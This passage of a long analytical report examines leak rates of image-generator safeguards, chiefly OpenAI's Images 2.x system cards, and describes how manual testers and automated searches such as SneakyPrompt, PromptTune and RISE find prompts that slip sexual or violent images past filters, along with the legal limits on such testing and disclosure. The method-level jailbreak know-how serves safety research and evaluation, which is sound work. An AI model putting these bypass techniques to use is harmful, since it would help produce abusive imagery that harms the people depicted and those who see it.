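This is 22.0% × 3.9%, or 0.87%, in instant mode and 6.7% × 12.5%, or 0.84%, in thinking mode. The difference is far too small to be meaningful on these numbers.

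### What happens when someone keeps trying

A leak rate of 0.87 per cent means about one violative image in 115 attempts. The formula from the Grok case, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives the chance of at least one leak in *k* independent attempts. With *p* = 0.87 per cent:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one violative image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 265 | 90% |

One person could make 80 attempts in an afternoon, so a safeguard that works more than 99 per cent of the time on each try can still fail against someone patient. The figure of 80 is rough because the test found only 27 leaks. The true leak rate could reasonably be between about 0.6 and 1.3 per cent, so an even chance of a leak could take between about 55 and 120 attempts.

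A company that watches for repeated blocks could detect someone who keeps trying. In instant mode, the checks would catch an average of about 17 violative images from someone who made 80 attempts like those in the test, so the company could act before the eightieth attempt. In thinking mode, they would catch only about five, which would give the company less to notice. OpenAI reports that it has expanded its monitoring and has suspended some accounts over continuing attempts at biological misuse.

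### Why the average doesn't apply to one prompt

The calculation above describes someone who picks a new prompt at random from OpenAI's test set each time. It does not describe someone who repeats one prompt, because different prompts can have very different leak rates. An average of 0.87 per cent could arise in at least these ways:

| How the leaks might be spread over the prompts | One prompt picked at random and tried 80 times | The leakiest kind of prompt tried 80 times |
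|---|---|---|
| Every prompt leaks 0.87% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| One prompt in 20 leaks 17.4% of the time, the rest never | 5% | almost 100% |
| 27 of the 3,112 prompts always leak, the rest never | 0.9% | 100% |

Every row has the same average, but the risk differs. If the leaks are concentrated in a few prompts, most people who repeat a prompt will fail however many times they try, while anyone with a leaky prompt will succeed quickly. In the second row, someone with a leaky prompt has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within four attempts.

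The middle column uses the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises more and more slowly as the leak rate *p* increases. Prompts with above-average leak rates therefore raise the overall chance of success by less than prompts with below-average rates lower it. As a result, putting the average leak rate into the formula gives the highest possible chance of success over repeated attempts for a prompt picked at random, but the result can be far too low for a prompt chosen because it works.

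The altered prompt belongs to the second kind. Mindgard publicised it because it produced violative images, and people share prompts for the same reason, so the prompts that spread are likely to have a much higher leak rate than the average prompt in a company's test set. For example, a prompt might always pass the prompt check and produce a violative image half the time. If the image check missed 17.3 per cent of those images, as it did in the test, the leak rate would be 8.7 per cent, ten times the average. A user would then have an even chance of receiving at least one violative image within about eight attempts.

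In instant mode, OpenAI's test produced one image per prompt, so it can't show how the leaks were spread. The repeated runs in thinking mode could show more, but OpenAI reports only the totals. The 58 missed images may have come from 58 prompts or far fewer.

### Images 2.5, by type of content

OpenAI revised its checks for Images 2.5, released on 8 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), language models now assess a request before it reaches the image model. The company had earlier said that classifiers did this. The system also checks an uploaded picture together with the prompt, since a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding instruction can together produce a harmful edit. OpenAI now says the safety reasoning model is trained to consider the intent behind a prompt as well as the content policies. A check that considers intent seems better suited to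 prompts made harmful by a one-word change than one that looks for forbidden subjects, but OpenAI gives no results for such prompts.

It does give results by type of content for the model's two versions, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 for comparison. Each attempt had one of three outcomes: the model produced an acceptable image, the safeguards blocked the attempt, or the user would have seen an image that violated policy.

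| Type of prompt | Sunburst: acceptable image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: violative image shown | Flare: violative image shown | Images 2.0: violative image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
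| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The rows for sexual and violent prompts have similar figures in the columns for images shown, but the sexual category relied much more on blocking. Only about a tenth of the sexual prompts ended in an acceptable picture, so blocking provided nearly all the protection. Most attempts at violence and gore ended in an acceptable picture, which left much less for the checks to block. A new prompt that gets around the checks is therefore more likely to produce an unacceptable picture if it is sexual.

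Flare's results for violence repeat the pattern from thinking mode. Flare produced acceptable pictures more often than Images 2.0 (85.9 per cent of the time instead of 81.6), and the safeguards blocked fewer attempts (12.2 per cent instead of 16.5). The same share of violative images reached the user with both models.

The overall leak rate fell from 1.64 per cent with Images 2.0 to 1.09 per cent with Sunburst, but this could be chance. OpenAI compared the models on the same prompts, and none of the differences in violative images shown, overall or in any category, was statistically significant. The counts in several categories must have been tiny. The percentages for sexual prompts would fit a set of 193 prompts, with one leaked image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. The extremism results would fit a set of 39 prompts, with only one leak, from Images 2.0.

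OpenAI's table groups jailbreak attempts under "other", along with religious satire, compromising pictures of real people and several other things, so readers can't tell how well the checks handle jailbreaks in particular.

The comparison also gives Images 2.0 a leak rate of 1.64 per cent, nearly twice the 0.87 per cent that OpenAI had reported in April. The model had the same name, but the test prompts, the grading or the configuration of the safeguards may have changed. Comparing the April figure with Sunburst's 1.09 per cent would therefore wrongly suggest that the newer model is worse. The two figures for Images 2.0 differ by 0.77 percentage points, while Images 2.0 and Sunburst differ by only 0.55 points in the same comparison, so differences between tests can be larger than differences between models.

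### Images 2.6 and moving pictures

OpenAI released the next version on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page includes a system card for it. The news site Arab48 summarised the results in *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). On 3,077 prompts meant to elicit content that violates policy, the safeguards failed to block such content in 1.72 per cent of cases with the new Sunburst and 2.14 per cent with the new Flare. These rates match 53 and 66 of the 3,077 prompts, so they are probably leak rates in the same sense as before.

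Both are higher than the rates OpenAI reported for Images 2.5 in September. But Arab48 adds that OpenAI tested the two generations against each other and found no statistically significant difference overall, which is better evidence than a comparison between two cards. These results don't show a clear improvement either.

Images 2.6 can also make short animations, which are a new problem for the image check because the motion or the order of the frames may be unacceptable even when each frame is acceptable. OpenAI set some stricter limits on animations than on still pictures and acknowledged that these violations remain hard to detect.

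Even a low leak rate can matter at OpenAI's scale. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the company's output at 4 billion images a week. The 2 per cent leak rate can't be applied to all of them, because hardly any users write prompts like those in the tests. If one request in 100,000 were of that kind, there would be about 40,000 a week, and a 2 per cent leak rate would let through about 800 violative images. The one in 100,000 is invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

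### Google's and xAI's systems

OpenAI's recall figures don't apply to Gemini or Grok, which have different models and safeguards. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, gives some idea of how Google's image model Nano Banana Pro behaves. The model often changed risky prompts to produce safer pictures, which the researchers call "implicit sanitization". OpenAI trained its thinking mode to do something similar. Seedream 4.5, another image model in the evaluation, either blocked a request or let it through, and the resulting pictures tended to be highly toxic or disturbing.

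On one set of test prompts, 52 per cent of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe, against 40 per cent of Seedream's, and both models did badly on violent and disturbing content. The 52 per cent can't fairly be compared with OpenAI's 99.1 per cent, because the prompts and grading were different. If Google's system also softens requests it recognises as risky, it may share a weakness of OpenAI's thinking mode, in which the images that still violate policy are the hardest to recognise.

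Grok refused Mindgard's prompt when Axios tried it, so some part of the system can block such a request. It is unclear whether the chat model, a prompt check or an image check was responsible.

### How far to trust OpenAI's figures

OpenAI wrote the test prompts, built the checks and ran the grader. People who design both a safeguard and its test tend to think of the same attacks for both. Mindgard's altered prompt came from a joke on social media, which is not an obvious place to look for test prompts about violence and sexual content. This doesn't make OpenAI's results dishonest, and the company has published more than it needed to, including the number of images that got through.

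The test set is also fixed, and OpenAI warns that its findings apply only to that set and to the models and safeguards it tested. Running the same prompts on two models is a good way to compare them, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when people reword a prompt after a refusal, as Mindgard did after OpenAI added safeguards and as automated searches do many times. A company that keeps reusing the set may also improve its checks on those prompts more than on others.

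The automated grader adds another uncertainty. Judging each image ten times reduces random mistakes but can't correct one that the grader makes every time. The grader and the safety reasoning model both apply OpenAI's policies, and if they have similar training they may miss the same violations. An image that both wrongly passed would count as a safe outcome. In the instant-mode test, the grader passed 2,427 images. If 1 per cent of those images were violations that the checks had also missed, there would have been about 24 more leaks, nearly doubling the leak rate.

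The grader could also be too strict, which would make the true leak rate lower than OpenAI's figure. People could check the grader by examining all the images it counted as leaks and a random sample of those it passed. For instant mode, a sample of 500 passed images would be enough to show whether 1 per cent or more of the passed images were violations, since at least five would then be expected in the sample.

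## How do testers find such prompts by hand, and what limits them?

A tester can find a prompt like Mindgard's without special software. The tester notices that a system does something odd, guesses why, changes one thing in the request and counts the results. This takes more patience than technical skill. Testing is limited because some of the pictures may be illegal to create, even for a test, and because somebody has to look at them.

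### Starting from a joke

An image generator accepts almost any text, so a tester who makes up prompts from scratch will spend most of the time on ones that produce normal images. Starting from a viral prompt saves much of that effort because many people have already tried it and posted the results, and some have tried their own variations.

Popular prompts are more useful to testers when they produce disturbing images that users didn't ask for. People who asked for a photo to be restored hadn't requested anything creepy, so the results suggested that the system was choosing subjects badly. TechRadar's *‘Horrifying’ — Reddit users are creating uncanny valley photos with ChatGPT* describes a less useful case, in which people asked ChatGPT for creepy pictures with little other direction, so a creepy picture was the correct response.

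Testers still have to measure how often a prompt goes wrong. Its popularity doesn't show this, because people post their strangest pictures and not the dull ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

The tester next guesses at the cause. For the photo joke, a reasonable guess is that the system invents a picture because the prompt treats a missing file as present. To check, the tester could attach an ordinary photo and keep the wording the same. If the strange pictures stop, the missing file matters. The tester then undoes that change before trying another, because changing two things at once would make it unclear which one mattered.

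Results are partly random, so testers need to run each version of a prompt many times. Each run should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages can influence the chat model. Testers should also alternate between versions rather than finish one before starting the next, because safeguards can change during testing. Graphic Online's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a copy of the BBC's report, mentions that OpenAI was still rolling out protections after its first response. If a tester ran the viral prompt on Monday and the altered prompt on Thursday, a safeguard added on Wednesday could look like an effect of the wording.

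Changing one element at a time can miss combinations, because two changes that each do nothing alone may have a large effect together. If a prompt has five elements that can each be present or absent, this method requires six versions, including the original, while testing every combination requires 2⁵ = 32. At 50 runs per version, that is 300 attempts compared with 1,600. Few people would do the larger test by hand, which is one reason researchers also use automated searches.

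### What makes a finding credible

A tester who tries many variations will probably find one that looks unusually harmful by chance. Suppose someone tries 40 variations ten times each, and each run has a 5 per cent chance of producing a violative image. There is a 37 per cent chance that at least one variation produces three or more violative images. The tester could then report a 30 per cent success rate for a wording that is no worse than the other 39.

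To avoid this, the tester should fix a number of attempts in advance, rerun the most promising variation that many times, and report only the new results. Refusals have to count as attempts. As a control, the tester should run the unaltered prompt the same number of times, since it may also produce some violative images.

A grader also has to use a written policy to decide which pictures break the rules. The grader should not know which prompt produced each picture, because a person who expects the altered prompt to be worse may judge its borderline pictures more harshly.

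Mindgard's July post and the press coverage supply little of this:

| What a sound test needs | What the public account of the ChatGPT case gives |
|---|---|
| Unaltered control | Partly: Mindgard started from the viral prompt and called its pictures creepy, but gave no counts |
| Fixed number of attempts | No number |
| Blind grading | No description of how anyone graded the pictures |
| Reported rate | No rate |

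One well-documented picture is enough to show that the failure can happen. The missing items matter for claims about how often it happens and how much the changed wording contributed to it.

Testers also need counts to show that a fix works. A company that closes a case after a few refusals of the reported prompt has little evidence that the fix worked. If a prompt fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, because a prompt with that rate would fail 20 times running about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes about 60 straight failures, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300.

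Even a carefully measured rate applies to only one prompt on one version of a system. The child-safety industry alliance Tech Coalition's guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* suggests repeating red-teaming when a model or product changes materially. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* system card warns that the model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing if safeguards failed, a risk that Mindgard's tests in May could not have measured.

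### When a test could be a crime

Mindgard stopped before finding out whether more testing would produce pictures bad enough to involve the police, as Garraghan told Axios he suspected.

Testers can normally reduce the legal risk by not asking for anything illegal. This helps much less when a prompt leaves the subject open, because the system may produce an illegal picture anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that one picture in 1,000 would be illegal. A tester who made 800 attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of creating at least one. Doing so by accident might not be a crime, but a tester who already had reason to expect such a picture would find it harder to argue that it was an accident.

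A developer can test prompts without creating pictures by disconnecting the image model and recording only whether the prompt check would have stopped each request. This works for requests that name a forbidden subject, but it would show little about the altered prompt, whose problem appears mainly in the picture. Outside testers usually can't disconnect the image model.

Mindgard is a British company, and British law has been especially restrictive. According to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025), developers could not test whether their models would produce child sexual abuse material, because creating or possessing it was a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed allowing such tests by letting ministers designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

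The plan also covers some images of adults. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) lists extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images alongside child sexual abuse material. This is relevant to the altered prompt, which combined sex and violence.

Testers would get this protection only if ministers made regulations creating the defences and authorised them to use those defences, according to a UK government policy paper. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but in July the law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act*, still described the Act as not fully in force. Ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet, and until they do, a company like Mindgard should assume that it has no special protection.

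The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating sexual images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. An August copy of the Act marks this offence as not yet in force. A "thing" can be information in electronic form, so a court might conceivably apply the offence to a prompt written for that purpose. The altered prompt probably would not qualify, because its purpose was different. The offence has defences for investigating crime and for the work of the security services and the regulator Ofcom, but no general defence for research. The Act does allow a "legitimate reason" defence for its new offence of possessing pornographic images of strangulation.

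Under another British law that applies to deepfakes, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent, as Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports. A tester can still check for this weakness with photos of a consenting colleague.

The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants the government to make testing compulsory. A legal defence for testers only helps companies that already want to test, which supports the charity's argument. But a duty to test would be unworkable until that defence exists.

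US law does not clearly protect testers. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* says that federal obscenity law can apply to computer-generated sexual images of children even if no real child exists. In a New York Times article quoted by Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argued that the law does not adequately distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. This deters companies from testing.

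She wants Congress to create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith and follow set rules. According to Newser, she compares this with the protection that the US Justice Department gave good-faith security researchers in 2022. The comparison supports the principle, but that policy concerned hacking and does not permit anyone to create illegal images.

In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks US states to enable similar protection through a safe harbour for good-faith prevention work. It also asks them to clarify when an attempt to create such material is a crime. States would be wise to do both together, because if they clarified only the law on attempts, even a test request that the system refused might be treated as a crime.

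EU member states largely write their own criminal law, subject to minimum standards set by EU directives. A test that is lawful in one member state may therefore be a crime in another, and there seems to be no EU-wide equivalent of the planned British defence.

Developers who leave their models untested also put themselves at risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that providing a model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to legal risk for what users create with it.

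### When a test breaks the company's rules

Outside testers can lose their accounts even when their testing is legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that usage policies generally prohibit the inputs that testers need to try, and that companies can enforce those policies by closing accounts or taking legal action. Read literally, OpenAI's rules against bypassing safeguards would forbid Mindgard's work.

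Companies can solve part of this problem by promising not to ban or sue people who test in good faith, but they cannot waive the criminal law. They may also have less freedom to excuse some tests in future. Ofcom plans to require platforms to ban users who generate child sexual abuse material and stop them from returning, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. The duties should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves. A tester who produced such an image by accident could lose access permanently unless the platform had a way to recognise authorised work.

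### The people who look at the pictures

People who moderate violent and sexual material for a living have reported lasting psychological harm, and a tester who repeats a prompt many times sees the same kind of material. Nightingale's distress after seeing ChatGPT's pictures therefore doesn't suggest he was unsuited to the work. Open-ended prompts make the work harder because testers don't know what the next picture will show. The child-safety organisation Thorn sells AI companies services that include planning for staff wellbeing.

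Measuring reliably how often a prompt fails takes many runs, which exposes testers to more harmful images. A prompt that produces images that violate policy a third of the time would yield about 33 of them in 100 runs, and a second reviewer would have to look at them all. Blurring the images or showing them in black and white probably helps, but it makes borderline cases harder to judge.

Testers can also limit the number of violative images they see instead of the number of attempts. If they decide beforehand to stop at the fifth such image, and reaching it takes *n* attempts, an unbiased estimate of the success rate is 4/(*n* − 1). A test that ended on the fortieth attempt would give 4/39, or about 10 per cent. Dividing five by 40 would tend to give too high a rate, because the test always ends on a violative image. The estimate is rough, but it is much more informative than a few chosen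 pictures.

### Telling the company

Mindgard says it received only automated replies to its reports on the altered prompt. This may be partly because companies built their reporting systems for security flaws, such as a bug that exposes users' data. Many run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting such flaws, but the rules may exclude jailbreaks that only produce prohibited content. These jailbreaks are also hard to handle as bugs because they work only some of the time, and an engineer can block one wording without removing the cause.

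A tester who gets no useful reply has to decide how long to wait before publishing. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) records that Mindgard found its earlier, more elaborate jailbreak on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February, 22 days later. It gave xAI 32 days. Software security researchers often allow about 90 days. A shorter wait is easier to defend for a chatbot, because its developer can change the servers without waiting for users to install an update. But a new filter may take days while retraining a model takes months, so a short deadline favours the quick fix that Mindgard complained about.

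### Publishing or withholding the wording

The best argument for going public is that OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, according to Graphic Online, although the company had known about the problem since May. Publication also lets other companies check their own products and lets outsiders check the claim.

The argument for keeping the wording secret is that anyone can use a short prompt immediately. The BBC did not reveal what the researchers typed. Malwarebytes went further and did not link to Mindgard's post, partly because the pictures could distress readers even when redacted and partly because OpenAI had apparently not responded to the report.

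Keeping the altered prompt secret offers less protection than usual, because the viral prompt is public and the altered one differs by only a word or two. Anyone who reads that a small change was enough knows roughly where to look. Explaining in detail how the change works would reveal even more. Secrecy still prevents copying and pasting, which probably accounts for most casual misuse.

These arguments can be reconciled, because the pressure on OpenAI came from news of the failure, not from publication of the wording. A tester can give the exact prompt privately to the company and a few independent testers, and publish the counts, the model version and the grading policy so that the public can judge how serious the problem is.

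The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt, which is a code calculated from the text. The tester must first add a long random string to the prompt and keep it secret. Otherwise people could hash small changes to the viral prompt until one matched. If the wording later becomes public, the tester can release the random string so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the wording is what the tester used.

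Other affected companies need the exact prompt too. Mindgard says its prompt and later variations worked on several models besides ChatGPT, but the timeline in its July post lists a report only to xAI.

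## How do automated searches find such prompts, and how often do they succeed?

A program can vary a prompt, check the resulting picture and keep the changes that work, repeating this thousands of times without anyone having to look at most of the pictures. Researchers have reported success rates from zero to 100 per cent for such searches, depending largely on which system they attacked and what they counted as a success. In one of the more careful recent tests, a search tried each prompt three times on three commercial image models, and about 3 to 13 per cent of its prompts produced images that violated content rules.

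### The search loop

Most searches start with a goal, such as a picture containing nudity. A language model or a simpler program proposes a prompt, and the search sends it to the image generator, which returns a picture or a refusal. A second program, the judge, scores the picture on whether it violates the policy and how well it matches the goal. The search keeps the highest-scoring prompts, makes variants of them and tests those the same way.

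The judge checks each picture against the policy so that the search doesn't reward harmless pictures that got past the safeguards. Checking it against the goal as well helps keep the search from drifting towards a different kind of picture.

The loop works only if some attempts score better than others. A well-protected system refuses nearly everything, and a refusal doesn't show how close the prompt came to working. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) at the security firm White Circle put OpenAI's moderation filter around a freely available image model and changed only how readily the filter blocked. At a lenient setting, 1,444 requests produced 51 images that their judge scored as violations. At a strict setting, 1,550 requests produced three, which is too few for a search to learn much from.

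One older search method trained on the lenient setting got violations in 13 per cent of its images there, but none when the researchers switched to the strict setting with the same image model. High success rates on lightly protected models are therefore a poor guide to how well a search would work against ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Searching over words

Early searches changed one prompt at a time. SneakyPrompt, which Yang, Hui and colleagues released in 2023, replaces the parts of a prompt that trigger a filter. It chooses the replacements by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score.

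Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, re-ran SneakyPrompt on SDXL-Turbo, a freely available image model, behind three simple filters. One looks for forbidden words, one classifies the text of the prompt, and one classifies the picture. SneakyPrompt got past the word filter every time and the picture filter at least 97 per cent of the time, after an average of two to ten requests per prompt. It got past the text classifier 46 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the set of prompts.

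Phrases with different meanings can produce similar-looking pictures. Perception-guided substitution, a method that Huang, Liang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, exploits this by using a language model to replace wording that a filter would recognise.

Jiang and colleagues also built their own search, PromptTune. They had a language model rewrite each of 66,000 unsafe prompts in two ways, sent both versions to the protected image model, and then trained the language model to prefer the version that had worked better. Gathering this data would have taken about 132,000 requests, but the trained model can rewrite a new prompt in a single attempt. Its rewrites of new prompts got past the word filter at least 97 per cent of the time, the text classifier 70 to 83 per cent and the picture filter 66 to 85 per cent.

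These figures are bypass rates, which count how often a filter let something through, whether or not the result was a violative image. They can be misleading. In one of the researchers' own tests, any search would have scored 100 per cent, because the picture filter let all 100 violent prompts through before anyone had altered a word. Its makers had presumably designed it to detect sexual content.

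PromptTune used CLIP, a model that measures how closely a picture matches a piece of text, as a limited judge during training. CLIP scored how well each picture matched the original unsafe prompt, without applying a policy.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tried both older methods on DALL·E 3, a commercial system, and people who checked the images found no violations from either. The researchers had first reproduced the original results on lightly protected models, where SneakyPrompt succeeded 100 per cent of the time and perception-guided substitution 96 per cent. Their test of perception-guided substitution was not an exact copy, because the original prompts are not public and GPT-4, which had done the rewriting, now refuses to do it. Still, companies change their safeguards often, so a published method may well have stopped working.

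### Searching over strategies

RISE, White Circle's method, edits a strategy rather than a single prompt. A strategy here is a set of written instructions for turning any scene into a prompt, so one strategy can produce many different prompts.

The researchers supply a definition of the violation and three to five one-sentence scene descriptions. A language model with its refusals removed writes the strategies and then follows them to write prompts. RISE tries each prompt three times and keeps the highest score. It ranks a strategy by its three best prompts, because nearly all prompts fail on a well-protected system and an average would mostly show how often the strategy avoided an obvious block. It then bases new strategies on the best ones. After 2,500 requests, RISE stops changing the strategies, picks the best five and uses another 1,500 requests on new prompts from them.

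This table puts the results together. SneakyPrompt appears twice because both research groups re-ran it.

| Search | Image model | Requests | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | SDXL-Turbo behind one of three filters | 2 to 10.5 per prompt, on average | Getting past the filter | 46–100% |
| SneakyPrompt | DALL·E 3 | Not stated | Violation confirmed by a person | 0% |
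| Perception-guided substitution | DALL·E 3 | Not stated | Violation confirmed by a person | 0% |
| PromptTune | SDXL-Turbo behind one of three filters | About 132,000 in training, then 1 per prompt | Getting past the filter | 66–100% |
| RISE | DALL·E 3 | 4,000 | Violation confirmed by a person, in at least one of three images | 13.3% |
| RISE | Nano Banana 2 | 4,000 | Same | 9.5% |
| RISE | GPT-Image-2 | 4,000 | Same | 3.3% |

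The RISE rates are for nudity and come from the final 1,500 requests. GPT-Image-2 is the name developers use for the image model in ChatGPT Images 2.0. The targets have become much harder and the definition of success much stricter, so the decline in the last column doesn't mean that searches have become worse.

To check whether using strategies explained RISE's results, the researchers ran the same search on individual prompts. On their strict test system, the success rate fell from 3.7 to 0.9 per cent. One reason is that if a prompt produces a violative image one time in 100, three tries will produce none 97 per cent of the time, and the search will probably discard the prompt. A strategy's score combines results from many prompts, so the search is less likely to miss a rare success. The strategies also led to more varied prompts.

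RISE still depended on human expertise. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote a starting strategy and general advice on how to improve it, although they describe the definition and the scenes as the only human input. When they removed the advice and cut the strategy to a bare instruction, the success rate fell to 0.3 per cent.

Good starting prompts helped the other searches too. When Jiang and colleagues started SneakyPrompt from PromptTune's rewrites, its success rate against the text classifier rose to 96–98 per cent, and it needed fewer requests. RPG-RT, another recent search, starts from prompts written by people and rarely moves far from them. It found no violations when Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it simpler starting prompts. The viral prompt gave Mindgard a similarly good starting point.

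None of these searches was likely to find Mindgard's altered prompt, because they target a particular kind of picture and the altered prompt named no subject. Finding similar cases would require searching for harmless-seeming prompts that produce any kind of violation. Li, Chen and colleagues designed ART, a 2024 search, to protect ordinary users from such surprises. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran ART's models on their own strict test system, they confirmed no violations.

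RISE's success rates therefore measure how often someone who wants a prohibited picture can get one using a search, not how many popular prompts are a word or two away from producing one.

### How a weak judge inflates the results

When violations are rare, most of the images a judge flags can be harmless even if it classifies most images correctly. Suppose a search produces 1,000 images, of which 20 are violations, and the judge catches 70 per cent of those, or 14. If it also flags 3 per cent of the 980 harmless images, that adds about 29 false alarms, so only about a third of the flagged images are real violations.

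Automated search makes a judge's errors matter more, because it keeps whatever scores highly, including images the judge wrongly marks as harmful. When RPG-RT was tested against DALL·E 3, its own judge, a nudity detector called NudeNet, counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes. A more reliable judge found three violating images among the 990 attempts in that run. An older method, curiosity-driven red-teaming, had a success rate of 100 per cent according to its own judge and zero according to the more reliable one.

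To find a more reliable judge, Kharlapenko and colleagues collected human ratings of about 1,300 generated images. The raters marked each image as showing an explicit violation, a borderline case, or a weak violation or none, and only explicit violations counted. The researchers then compared several automatic judges with the human ratings. These are the results for nudity in images from DALL·E 3:

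| Judge | Share of its flagged images that were violations | Share of violations it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written criteria | 67% | 70% |
| NudeNet | 67% | 8% |
| InternVL2 | 35% | 79% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, was the best of the four, but a third of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. The researchers therefore used it to guide the search but counted only the violations that people confirmed. This lowered the success rate from 24.4 to 13.3 per cent on DALL·E 3, from 15.8 to 9.5 per cent on Nano Banana 2, and from 5.1 to 3.3 per cent on GPT-Image-2.

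The search might also have learned to exploit Gemini's particular mistakes. The human check guards against counting such images as successes. Several other models also agreed with Gemini on 75 to 84 per cent of 582 images.

The human-confirmed rates may be somewhat too low, because people can confirm only the violations that the judge flagged. In a sample of 64 images from GPT-Image-2, people found 21 violations, and Gemini, the judge, caught 15 of them. If it missed the same share during the search, the true rate would be about 4.6 per cent instead of 3.3. It may have missed a larger share, because the researchers deliberately included extra high-scoring images in the main set of nudity images they used for calibration, which makes a judge's misses look rarer than they are.

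Human ratings are also imperfect. The raters belonged to the research team, so they were not independent, and they disagreed fairly often. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, 0.37 for graphic violence and 0.24 for hateful imagery.

This is why the researchers use nudity to compare methods, but it also means that the best-known RISE figures leave out violence, which was a large part of what Mindgard reported. On GPT-Image-2, RISE's estimated success rate was 19.1 per cent for graphic violence, compared with 3.3 per cent for nudity. The violence estimate is rougher. The judge flagged 38.1 per cent of prompts, and the researchers halved this because only half of the flagged images in a small rated sample were explicit violations. Even if the true figure is well below 19 per cent,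 the nudity rate is probably a poor guide to how GPT-Image-2 handles violence.

### The figures in the press

EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which retells a Startup Fortune report, gives RISE's success rates for five image models. Judging by two of those rates, newer models seem easier to break than the ones they replaced.

| Image model | Prompts with at least one violative image in three | Rate per image, if images are independent | In White Circle's paper? |
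|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 4.7% | Yes |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.3% | Yes |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | 7.4% | No |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% | Yes |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 2.7% | No |

The three figures for older models match the paper. The paper has no results for Nano Banana 2.1 or Flare, perhaps because the researchers tested them later. Those two figures come only from the press accounts.

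This matters because the paper reports each success rate before and after people checked the images. GPT-Image-2's rate was 5.1 per cent before checking and 3.3 per cent after. If Flare's 7.8 per cent is also a checked rate, attacks succeeded 2.4 times as often on Flare as on GPT-Image-2. If it is the judge's unchecked rate, they succeeded only about 1.5 times as often. EURweb presents the 7.8 and 3.3 per cent figures as comparable, so 7.8 per cent is more likely a checked rate, but its description of the grading doesn't settle the question.

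The rates also depend on giving each prompt three tries. If the tries are independent, solving the formula for repeated attempts for *q*, the chance of a violative image on each try, gives

*q* = 1 − (1 − 0.078)^(1/3) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 per cent per image. The tries are probably not independent, because some prompts work much better than others. If every successful prompt had produced exactly one violative image, the rate per image would be 2.6 per cent, and if every successful prompt had produced three, it would be 7.8. The figure of 2.7 is therefore close to the lowest possible value, and the true rate per image is probably higher.

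EURweb rightly warns that these rates do not measure how often everyday users will encounter explicit images. The rates also describe models that companies replace quickly. *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana*, a comparison the design company Linearity made on 4 December 2026, used version 2.6 of Flare but still used Nano Banana 2.1. The result for Google's model may therefore have stayed relevant for longer.

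### Why White Circle and OpenAI disagree about Flare

In OpenAI's test, 1.04 per cent of sexual prompts led to an image that violated policy with Flare, compared with 2.07 per cent with Images 2.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Flare appeared to do about as well as Images 2.0 or better in that test, but worse in White Circle's.

The tests differ in almost every respect:

| | White Circle | OpenAI |
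|---|---|---|
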